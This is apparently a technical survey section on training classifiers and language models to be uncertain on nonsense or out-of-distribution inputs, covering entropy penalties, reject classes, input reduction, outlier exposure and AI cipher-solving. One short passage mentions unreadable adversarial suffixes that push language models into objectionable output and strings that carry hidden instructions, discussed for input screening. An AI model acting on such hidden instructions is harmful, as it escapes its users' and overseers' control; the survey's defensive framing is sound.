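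People can check many of these solutions even though they could not read the input. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the model guessed that a German message contained the place name "Rosenow" twice, wrote its own Enigma simulator, and found the key. Anyone can set a simulator to that key and check whether the output is German. *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (Netzwoche, 2026) describes five messages that a German agent sent in 1944. A researcher working with AI models traced their key to a Dutch prayer book from 1893, and that key decrypted all five.

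Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old puzzle by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart in 44 minutes, as Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*. The puzzle is two lines of 32 numbers each, in a book with 32 numbered petitions. The first number in each line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. A wrong rule would almost certainly have produced letters that spelled no words.

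The successes are a selected sample, though, because Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers and steered it away from the hardest ones, such as the last unsolved panel of Kryptos, a sculpture at the CIA. In 2025 the sculptor complained of a flood of wrong solutions to that panel from people who had used chatbots and were "totally convinced", according to Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions*. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but a user who cannot check a reading still can't tell whether it is correct or made up. The historian Benjamin Breen writes in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that the most important condition for using these models on historical problems is that a solution can be "clearly proven or disproven".

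### What forced uncertainty costs

Suppose that shuffled reviews still reveal their sentiment 90% of the time. Log loss, the average of $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the correct label, puts a price on each way of responding. A model that always answers 50/50 has a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. A model that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 does much better:

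$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

The same calculation works for other rates, and for a model that is overconfident:

| Probability given to the chosen label | Right 90% of the time | Right 85% | Right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| The true rate | 0.325 | 0.423 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.699 | 2.308 |

If $K$ labels have true probabilities $P$ given an input, predicting equal probabilities instead of $P$ raises the expected log loss by $\ln K - H(P)$, where $H$ is entropy. The increase is zero only when the input makes all labels equally likely.

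Overconfidence can be just as harmful. RoBERTa's average confidence on altered reviews was 99%. If a model with that confidence is right 85% of the time, its log loss is slightly higher than that of a model that always answers 50/50. So Gupta and colleagues were right that the model was too confident on shuffled text, but on reviews it should still be far from completely uncertain.

Forced uncertainty also makes a model miscalibrated about the original label. If its top label has a probability of 0.51 but is right 90% of the time, the model is underconfident. Training could remove even that slight preference, so that the model guesses at random and is right half the time. It would then be technically calibrated, but only because it no longer used the information in the input to predict the label.

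Gupta and colleagues tried three standard calibration methods and reported that none improved the model's response to meaningless inputs. But they measured how often the model kept its original label, which calibration is not meant to change. Temperature scaling, for instance, never changes which label scores highest. Their result does not show whether confidence moved closer to accuracy.

A developer therefore has to choose whether the model's probabilities should predict the label of the original text or what a person would conclude from the altered text. Crowd workers did about as well as chance on the scrambled sentence pairs, so a model that imitated them would give each label nearly equal probability, while a model calibrated to the original labels would often give one label a fairly high probability.

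### Whether any label applies

Gupta and colleagues would object that the original label is the wrong standard, since they argue that a shuffled sentence is not a sentence and so lies outside the task. Sinha and colleagues give a reason based on the theory that understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. On this view, a scrambled sentence has no meaning that could be true, so nothing can follow from it. Even then, equal probabilities are not the only sensible output. Sinha and colleagues also consider a model that always answers "neutral", since a meaningless string neither supports nor contradicts anything.

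The objection succeeds when the label describes the text itself, but not when it describes something the text is evidence of. A scrambled contract clause permits nothing, so it does not permit a sale even if the original clause did. But if the label is a film critic's opinion, a shuffled review is still evidence of it, though damaged, because the critic held that opinion before the words were shuffled.

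This complicates the usual way of making training data. When a developer shuffles labeled reviews, the resulting nonsense probably still contains clues to the original labels. Words drawn at random from a dictionary have no original label to recover, so the case for complete uncertainty about them is much stronger.

### Cues that people cannot check

A model that relies on cues people can't see is hard to oversee, even if it is accurate. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models use such features, no explanation of their decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If a network that reads medical scans had learned to rely on an artifact of one hospital's scanner, a doctor could not tell by looking at the scans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks of these features, "If humans could recognize them, would we use them in our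 own categorizations?" People would surely not use the scanner artifact, even if they could recognize it.

This is a good reason to limit what a model may decide on evidence nobody can check, even at some loss of accuracy. It is a weaker reason to train the model to look uncertain, because a model that answers 50/50 on shuffled reviews may still judge ordinary reviews by the same cues, and its overseers would have lost a way to notice that.

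Training a model to be uncertain about unreadable strings could make some oversight harder, because these strings can carry instructions. Duan and colleagues' search builds on earlier work that found unreadable suffixes that make language models produce objectionable text. Someone screening inputs for hidden instructions needs a model that translates such strings, and a model trained to treat them as meaningless would be useless for this.

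### Answering with a flag

A model can also give its best answer and warn that people would see no meaning in the input. Claude Fable 5.1 did this with a longer cipher of 285 numbers that Urquhart left. Jaff prints its report, which gives an eight-line poem with a gap in the fifth line. The model wrote that nine letters there came out as "conerthto" and that none of the several explanations it tried gave English, though it could have invented a phrase that fit the meter. It also reported that 231 of the 275 readable positions matched its rule exactly and that settling the rest would require a physical copy of the book.

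A classifier needs two outputs for such inputs, one for the label and one for the probability that people would call the input meaningless. A film review with its words sorted might get "negative, 0.85" and "meaningless to people, 0.95". Adding "invalid" to a single list of labels works badly. If "invalid" gets 0.95, the other labels share the remaining 0.05, and training that only rewards "invalid" on such inputs does nothing to keep their proportions informative. Averaging raters' verdicts into one set of probabilities also loses information, because a probability of 0.8 could mean either that the evidence is mixed or that some raters saw no meaning.

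A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. A historian working on a cipher will read it, but a program that sorts thousands of customer messages may keep the label and drop the warning. In that setting it is safer for the model to decline to answer, particularly if a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay.

Human judgments of meaninglessness also go out of date when models can read more than people can. Someone shown Urquhart's 64 numbers in 2025 without being told what they were would probably have called them meaningless, and a model trained on that judgment would have learned not to try interpreting them. Raters could be told where an input came from and asked whether an answer might exist, rather than whether they understand the input.

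Developers can also test a supposedly meaningless class of inputs by training a model to predict the original labels from it. If the model beats chance on new examples, the inputs still carry some information about the labels. Failure is much weaker evidence that they carry none, because a stronger model may find what a weaker one missed. For example, Jaff spent months trying to get models to solve a previously unsolved cipher, and only one of the models he tried produced a verified solution.

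## Training a model to be uncertain on nonsense

Once a developer has decided which inputs deserve uncertainty, they can change how a classifier handles them in three simple ways. Entropy regularization adds a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for spreading probability evenly across the classes on nonsense. A reject class gives the classifier an extra answer, "invalid", along with training examples of when to use it. A confidence threshold discards every answer whose probability falls below a set level, and it needs no retraining.

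The main experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The experiments are still useful because they compare the same kind of model with and without the training.

### The losses

Entropy regularization starts from the ordinary loss on a dataset $D$ and adds a term for a set $D'$ of meaningless inputs:

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ln p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\tilde x\in D'} H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\bigr)$$

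The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training minimizes $L$, so the entropy needs a minus sign. Gupta and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign, which would train a model to be more confident on nonsense. Sinha and colleagues similarly write "argmin" where their formula needs "argmax". Confidence fell in the first experiment and the second also worked roughly as intended, so the errors are presumably only in the printed formulas. Feng and colleagues give the objective correctly, as a quantity to maximize.

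A developer can also treat "equal probabilities" as the correct label for nonsense and use the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$, for $K$ possible answers. Both losses are lowest when all answers are equally likely, but they differ in how hard they push the model to get there. The push on the raw score $z_k$ of answer $k$ is the derivative of the loss:

$$\text{equal-probability target: } p_k - \frac{1}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{negative entropy: } p_k\bigl(\ln p_k + H(p)\bigr)$$

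For three answers, the push that lowers the top score is:

| Model's probabilities | Equal-probability target | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.67 | 0.008 |

The two are similar when the model is only moderately confident. At a confidence of 0.97 the entropy term is about five times weaker, and at 0.999 it almost vanishes, so it is weakest on the inputs that most need correcting. A larger $\lambda$ helps, but it also strengthens the term on every other meaningless input, and Gupta and colleagues found that large values tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

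A classifier with a reject class has $K+1$ possible answers and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, using "invalid" as the label for nonsense. On a nonsense input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the "invalid" logit is $p_{\text{invalid}} - 1$, so its magnitude is close to its maximum of 1 when the model gives "invalid" almost no probability. A reject class can also separate nonsense from valid but ambiguous inputs, which entropy alone can't do when both get the same prediction. For example, 50/50 may be the right prediction for a well-formed film review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot. A classifier trained to predict 50/50 on shuffled reviews gives the same output for both, while one with a reject class can label the shuffled review invalid.

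A threshold $\theta$ rejects an input if $\max_k p_k < \theta$. The developer needs some nonsense to choose $\theta$, but the model never trains on it. Thresholding works only if the model is already less confident on nonsense than on ordinary inputs. Temperature scaling cannot create that difference, and with only two possible answers it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence.

### How input reduction finds bad questions

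Feng and colleagues took their nonsense from input reduction, the method that cut the Tesla question down to "did". It scores each word $x_i$ of an input $x$ by how much the probability of the model's answer $y$ drops when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i) = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Calculating the words' scores exactly takes one run of the model per word, so the program approximates them with the gradient, which gives all the scores in one pass. It deletes the word with the lowest score, rescores the rest, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. To find shorter inputs, it follows up to five partly reduced versions at once. In the reading task, it shortens only the question, not the paragraph.

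One paragraph in the data states where both Super Bowl teams practiced, the Panthers at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The program first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question no longer specified a team, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. Its confidence stayed near 0.9 even when the question was reduced to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped by about half only when "Where" was deleted too.

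The effect also appeared in a second network. Feng and colleagues reduced 150 sentence pairs using one model and gave them to a model with a different design, which predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. Copies of the reading model saved earlier in training gave similar results, so overfitting in the last stages of training doesn't explain the effect.

### Training on the reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example and used the results as the meaningless set $D'$. They then further trained models that had finished ordinary training, alternating between two batches of regular examples and two batches of reduced ones. Afterwards they ran input reduction again on the retrained models and asked crowd workers to do the task with the newly reduced inputs.

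| Task | Model accuracy | Words left after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 |
| Questions about images (VQA) | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The human score for reading comprehension is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The sentence-pair score is the average over the three labels.

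Accuracy barely changed on any task. The largest improvement was in reading comprehension, where "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". Most people could answer that question, and the model's confidence in it was only 0.52. The human score hardly changed on the sentence pairs, and it fell slightly for pairs labeled "neutral".

Some of the improvement in human scores is expected, because people can learn more from five words than from two. To check whether length was the whole explanation, Feng and colleagues showed workers the original question with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random. In the reading task, workers preferred the input-reduction version 54% of the time before the training, which is close to chance, and 63% of the time afterwards. The retrained model was therefore keeping more words and also somewhat more sensible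 ones.

Feng and colleagues also trained models to be uncertain on randomly shortened inputs, which improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced questions. People found the randomly shortened questions almost as nonsensical as the ones from input reduction, yet only training on the latter changed the model. This is probably because input reduction selects nonsense on which the model keeps its answer, while random deletion often produces inputs the model already handles acceptably. Developers who use human judgments to identify inputs that deserve uncertainty therefore also need to find which of those inputs the model gets wrong.

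The second run of input reduction still produced defective questions. Workers scored 51.6 on them, compared with 80.6 on the full questions, so training reduced the original gap in scores between reduced and full questions by only about 40%. The first set of reduced questions was fixed before training started, and a new search could turn up defective questions missing from that set.

Input reduction is also an indirect test of this training, because it stops when the model's top answer changes, not when its confidence falls. A model could be almost completely unsure about "did" and still rank "Colorado Springs experiments" slightly above every other answer, so the program would keep deleting words. The length of the reduced inputs and the human scores may therefore understate how much the training lowered confidence.

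### The same test on pretrained models

Feng and colleagues mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates. If they were right, better-calibrated models should need more of the question. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested this in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* with BERT and XLNet, two language models pretrained on large amounts of text before training on questions. Other researchers had found such models to be better calibrated, including on unfamiliar inputs.

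Training the model to be uncertain on nonsense made no difference. Across six datasets, questions still shrank to between one and three tokens on average. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original 85% of the time. The most common result there was an empty question, in 40% of cases. The model could evidently pick the expected answer from the paragraph alone, perhaps because some phrases look like things people ask about.

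The reduced questions were also useful to models trained on other datasets. Longpre and colleagues tested these models on full questions, reduced questions and questions shortened at random to the same length. On average, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between the randomly shortened ones and the full ones. So the leftover words carry some information that applies across datasets, even though people can rarely use it.

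Longpre and colleagues then applied an entropy penalty to BERT. As in the earlier experiment, the reduced questions became longer and easier to understand, and people's F1 on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7, compared with 91.2 for full questions. Performance on the dataset used for training fell by only 0.2 points on average. But across twelve evaluation datasets, mostly from other sources, performance fell by an average of 2.7 points, and by 5.9 for the model trained on the SearchQA dataset.

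Feng and colleagues had measured accuracy only on data from the same source as the training data, where this loss hardly shows up. One would expect the loss if the penalty discouraged the model from using cues that people can't read but that help on unfamiliar data. But any extra training term might make a model less flexible, which could also explain the loss. The effect also varied a great deal. On a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the paragraphs, the penalty improved the SQuAD-trained model by 3.1 points and made the SearchQA-trained model worse by 4.0.

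### Three methods on word salad

Gupta and colleagues compared all three methods using RoBERTa and the nine destructive transformations described earlier, such as shuffling the words or deleting the less important half. On sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, the model's average confidence was 98.3% for intact pairs and 94.6% for pairs with a destroyed sentence.

All three tested calibration methods lowered the model's calibration error on ordinary text from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But after calibration, the model still kept its original label on about 80% to 82% of pairs with reordered words, compared with 82% before.

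The methods that train on nonsense generate it by applying every transformation to each example in half of the training set. For sentence pairs, this produces about four and a half meaningless examples for every ordinary one. The entropy-trained model cannot output the label "invalid", so it also uses a threshold.

| Method | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Sentence pairs: nonsense caught | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: nonsense caught |
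|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.3% | none | 94.0% | none |
| Threshold only | 83.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Reject class | 85.4% | 97.1% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

The confidence threshold alone did badly because the model was similarly confident on nonsense and ordinary inputs. Any cutoff high enough to catch most of the nonsense would also have rejected many ordinary inputs. Training on nonsense worked much better, and the reject class caught the most nonsense on all five datasets.

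The results don't clearly show whether entropy training or the reject class works better. On the sentence pairs, the reject class caught 8 points more nonsense than entropy training but kept 0.7 points less accuracy. Gupta and colleagues chose each threshold to catch as much nonsense as possible while keeping accuracy within three points of normal on held-out examples, so a different tolerance would have produced different numbers. A fair ranking would compare the methods at equal accuracy.

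They summarize the result as robustness "without a drop in performance", but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.9 points on four of the five datasets when the model had a reject class. That loss can outweigh the benefit when nonsense is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 sentence pairs were nonsense, a model with a reject class would catch 97 of them but give about 185 fewer correct answers on the rest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to answer nonsense than to fail on a real input.

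Besides lowering the model's confidence, entropy training had the side effect of changing its top answers on destroyed inputs. Before entropy training, the model usually gave a destroyed input the same label as the original. Afterwards it did so only about 35% of the time on average, about what random choice among three labels would give. Its top answers on these inputs therefore no longer carried the information about the original label that they had carried before.

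When the training data had too many examples made by deleting, repeating or replacing words, the model sometimes stopped learning and gave every input the same label. Using fewer of those examples fixed this.

### From one kind of nonsense to another

In the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues tested the models on the same nine kinds of nonsense they had trained on. In an appendix, they report the results of training a reject class on one kind and testing it on the others. The table gives the percentage of nonsense caught for four of the nine kinds.

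| Trained on | Shuffled | Copied and sorted | Half the words deleted | Machine-garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 99.6 | 98.8 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| Copied and sorted | 67.8 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Half the words deleted | 94.4 | 97.7 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Machine-garbled | 21.3 | 36.5 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

"Copied and sorted" replaces one sentence of the pair with an alphabetical list of the other sentence's words.

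Every model was nearly perfect at detecting the kind of nonsense it was trained on. Models trained on shuffled, sorted or reversed words also caught at least 98% of each other's nonsense, as expected, since all three kinds keep the words and change only their order. Results on less similar kinds were inconsistent. The model trained on shuffled sentences missed two thirds of the sentences with half their words deleted. The model trained on copied and sorted sentences missed almost all of these, and caught an average of only 33% across the eight kinds it had not seen. It had apparently learned to recognize alphabetized copies rather than nonsense in general.

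Training on sentences with deleted words generalized best, with the model catching an average of 87% of the other eight kinds of nonsense. Perhaps no simple sign gives away a sentence that is missing its less important half, so the model had to learn something more general. But it caught only 42% of the machine-garbled sentences. Crowd workers also accepted these as comprehensible more often than any other kind, so they may be the closest of the nine to strange text that a real person would write.

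A developer who wants broad protection should therefore train on many kinds of nonsense and test on kinds left out of training. All nine kinds here came from edits to real sentences in a few datasets. The table gives no direct evidence about category mistakes or questions with false premises, which are grammatical.

### One label for every shuffle

Sinha and colleagues retrained their larger RoBERTa to have high entropy on one scrambled version of each training pair. The share of MNLI pairs for which the model gave the correct label to at least one of 100 scrambled versions fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy on intact pairs barely changed, going from 90.5% to 90.8%.

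The large drop is easy to misread, because random guessing would score close to 1 on this measure. A model that gives every scrambled pair the same label scores about one third, because each of the three labels is correct for about a third of the pairs. The retrained model almost certainly did this, since it scored between 0.328 and 0.334 on all seven test sets. If its probabilities were nearly equal, a tiny constant preference for one label would be enough to make it choose that label every time.

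Sinha and colleagues describe the ideal model as "ambivalent" about scrambled sentences, but they measured only the model's top label. A model that called every scrambled pair "neutral" with 99% confidence would have scored the same. Gupta and colleagues reported that average confidence dropped after similar training, which makes real uncertainty the more likely explanation for Sinha and colleagues' result too.

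The model had trained only on scrambled MNLI pairs, but the effect carried over to scrambled pairs from two other datasets. One of these was Adversarial NLI, which was designed to be difficult for models. On intact pairs from its second and third rounds, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 25.8% and from 26.8% to 24.3%, respectively. Since guessing would give about 33%, these declines are little evidence of whether the model became worse at the task.

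### What newer models do with damaged text

Newer language models read damaged text better than RoBERTa did, and often better than people. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that earlier studies found GPT-4 and similar models could accurately reconstruct words with scrambled letters. Duan and colleagues suggest that models handle gibberish by filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words.

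Models can do some tasks well even when the words are out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning about problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and had them extract the answers. Models scored 62% to 90% when all the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but below 3% when the words were replaced with random ones. A model trained only to predict text did about as well on shuffled reasoning as one also trained to follow instructions, so the ability seems to come from the initial training.

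However, shuffling whole words leaves every number intact, often including the answer, so these models did not have to work out the mathematics from scrambled words. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) argues that small models largely copy numbers from certain positions in their reasoning. On school arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, a small Llama model still gave the right answer 77.0% of the time when the words in its reasoning were shuffled, but only 14.6% of the time when the shuffling also broke words and numbers into pieces.

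Models do worse when asked to restore the order itself. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to recover scrambled expressions. Of the expressions they could explain well in the correct order, they recovered only 18% when no neighboring parts were still together and 40% when two adjacent pairs were. So a model can extract an answer from shuffled text without being able to reconstruct the text. This makes shuffled text a poor choice of nonsense for training current models.

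Nonsense in the instruction is a different problem, because it is unclear what the model should do. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, replaced words in a question with random ones of the same grammatical type. A model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The researchers suggest that models associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects, so the pattern alone can trigger an answer. In this case, the word "Paris" may be a simpler explanation, since a person who had to guess might also say "France".

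The fault also differs between models. Shaib and colleagues gave two models sentence-pair problems with instructions garbled in this way. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.60, compared with 0.84 when synonyms replaced the original words. The smaller OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.61 to 0.33, about the score expected from guessing among three labels. The more capable model was apparently better at inferring the task from what remained. This ability helps users who type carelessly, but it also leads the model to act on instructions that nobody could have understood.

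A newer method related to input reduction shows a similar pattern. Developers often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) describes a program that deletes pieces of these examples and keeps each deletion only if the model's output still has the same logical content. Across six models, the program could remove an average of 65% of the characters. The two largest models needed the least text, and for one of them the program could remove 87%.

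This result is weaker evidence of a fault than the question "did". The program shortened the examples but not the user's request, and the remaining fragments were mostly labels and logical formulas that still showed the required format. It is reasonable for a capable model to need fewer hints. The study also used a single task with two test requests, so the percentages could be quite different for other prompts.

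Even measuring a language model's uncertainty is difficult. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) gave models random characters and nonsense syllables and measured how far their next-token probabilities were from even, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely certain). Three large models averaged about 0.30 on empty or meaningless prompts and 0.34 on ordinary text, so nonsense made them only slightly less certain. But these averages cover about 500 tokens of the model's own output, most of which follow text it had just written.

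The experiment may also have recorded the probabilities incorrectly. Hryszko reports a typical standard deviation of 0.44 within each output, close to the maximum of 0.46 for a mean of 0.30 on this scale. To produce that, the models would have to spread probability almost evenly over 128,000 tokens at most positions and be almost completely certain at the rest. A model that did this probably couldn't write readable text.

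A model's written reply to gibberish is easier to judge. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.5-9B received a jumble of symbols. In its reasoning, the model arrived at a reply that called the text unreadable and asked the user to send it again. It then kept rewriting that reply, removing and restoring the closing offer of help.

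## Training on examples from outside the task

A program that shuffles words makes only the kinds of nonsense its author thought of. Outlier exposure uses real data instead. Developers collect images or text from outside a classifier's task and train the classifier to be uncertain about all of it, hoping that it will then be uncertain about other unfamiliar inputs too. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. Their loss adds a cross-entropy term for the outliers $D_{\text{out}}$ to the ordinary loss on the task's own data $D_{\text{in}}$, with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes as the outliers' target:

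$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\ln p(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and in most experiments applied the loss briefly to a classifier that had already finished ordinary training.

To choose the outliers, a person judges a whole collection to be "not this task" rather than rating each input. Every item in the collection then gets the same training target. One of the classifiers sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Its outliers came from 80 million small images scraped from the web, excluding those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. That filter would not remove other photographs of cats, so some of the outliers were presumably cats. For a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or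 negative, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia.

A photograph of a violin means something to people, but it is a meaningless input for CIFAR-10 classification because it fits none of the ten classes. Other cases are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues counted pickup trucks, a class in the related dataset CIFAR-100, as outliers for a classifier that has "truck" among its answers, even though most people would call a pickup truck a truck.

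### What the detection scores measure

The classifier can detect outliers by flagging inputs for which its confidence falls below a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier assigns lower confidence to a randomly chosen outlier than to a randomly chosen ordinary input. A detector no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

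The false-positive rate is measured at a single threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, or 90% for text, and report the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Many later papers instead set it so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and report the share of outliers that also pass. Both rates are called "FPR95", but they aren't interchangeable. Below, "false alarms" means the first rate and "outliers accepted" means the second.

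### The results of 2018

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. On the film reviews, it reduced false alarms at 90% detection from 74.9% to 27.3%. The error rate on the original CIFAR-10 task rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

Even a false-positive rate of 9.5% is high if outliers are rare. If one input in 100 were an outlier, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

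The training carried over to new kinds of outlier. A classifier of house numbers that had seen natural photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis. The training helped much less when the outliers resembled the images the classifier was meant to recognize. When a classifier of 365 kinds of scene had to flag photographs from 69 other kinds of scene, its false alarm rate was 87.3% before the training and 87.5% after it. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to flag CIFAR-10 images, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%.

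In the film-review experiment, the test outliers included restaurant reviews from Yelp and film reviews from another website, IMDB. At 90% detection of the restaurant reviews, false alarms fell from 82.0% to 11.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a success, but the training made the classifier less confident on inputs that aren't meaningless by the definition used here. Anyone could tell that a glowing restaurant review is positive.

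### Why noise failed

Noise is easy to generate, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding it to the training images. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and got no better at detecting new outliers. The loss rewards any rule that separates the training images from the outliers, and the easiest rule was to check for that particular noise, which doesn't help with an outlier such as a violin. The models that learned to spot alphabetized sentences had the same problem.

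An input that people find obviously wrong can be a bad training example if whatever makes it obvious to them also gives the model a shortcut. With text, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after processing the outliers to look more like the task's own data. More varied outliers also helped. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more made little difference.

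Learning in the other direction was easier. Training on real photographs cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarms on random noise from 14.4% to 0.7%. But for a classifier of 200 kinds of object, false alarms on images made of random extreme pixel values fell only from 51.7% to 49.0%, so a developer concerned about noise still has to test on it.

The noise experiment is also an imperfect test of nonsense, because a photograph of a frog with some noise on it still shows a frog. If the training had generalized, the model could have learned to be uncertain about images that still have meaning.

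### Two kinds of uncertainty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's confidence is the wrong quantity to use for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier of cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of the features typical of cats, the classifier may confidently call it a cat, because its confidence reflects only which of the two labels fits better, even if neither fits.

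In one experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Ordinary photographs can also be mistaken for outliers. Many contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the model has good reason to be uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with real outliers, they found an AUROC of only about 0.6.

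One of their examples of failed detection is less convincing. A model trained on the MNLI sentence pairs stayed confident on pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a user would want the model to be confident there if its answers are right.

These classifiers had never seen outliers, and outlier exposure does give a model a reason to learn what distinguishes airplanes from cats. Li and colleagues respond that the model still has only the original classes to choose from, and that features which expose one set of outliers often fail on another. The loss makes the first point precise. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the densities of an input $x$ in the two collections, and $P(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for inputs from the task, then a model that minimized the loss perfectly would output

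$$p_k(x) = (1-w)\,P(k\mid x) + \frac{w}{K}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The weight $w$ measures how much $x$ resembles the outliers. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.75. The image could be blurry, with a 75% chance of being a cat ($w=0$), or it could be an unmistakable cat in a setting typical of the outlier collection ($w=0.5$). The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and raters' averaged verdicts have the same ambiguity.

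Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure by training two copies of a CIFAR-10 network, one with an outlier set called TIN-597 and one without. The outlier-trained copy was better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift, meaning inputs that fit none of the classes. It was no better at detecting MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs. It was also noticeably less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, contrary to the 2018 result.

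### Doubting a cartoon cat

The larger drawback appeared under covariate shift, where inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. Li and colleagues tested both copies on photographs of the same classes from two other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

The formula above explains why. A cartoon cat is still a cat to any person. But cartoons are very rare among CIFAR-10's photographs and more common among images from the web, so $w$ is close to 1 and the model is supposed to give every class nearly the same probability. The training data contain nothing to tell the model that an unfamiliar style matters less than an unfamiliar object. (The cartoon is an illustration. These experiments used photographs.)

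Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and prove a version of it:

$$\text{loss under covariate shift} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\text{out}} - \ln K\bigr]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the cross-entropy on outliers, which can't go below $\ln K$. As training lowers it toward that minimum, the middle term shrinks and the lower limit on the loss rises. The distance $d$ measures how differently the available networks can treat outliers and shifted inputs. If they can easily distinguish the two, $d$ is large and the theorem rules out very little. The constant $C$ is also unspecified, so the theorem shows that a conflict exists but not how severe it is.

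Their experiments give a better idea of the size. On CIFAR-10, training toward equal probabilities reduced the outliers accepted from 42.0% to 6.6%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%, but on noisy images it fell from 87.4% to 72.6%. A developer who tested only clean images would never notice. In another set of runs, they varied the weight $\lambda$:

| Weight of the outlier term | Outliers accepted | Errors on noisy images |
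|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.0005 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
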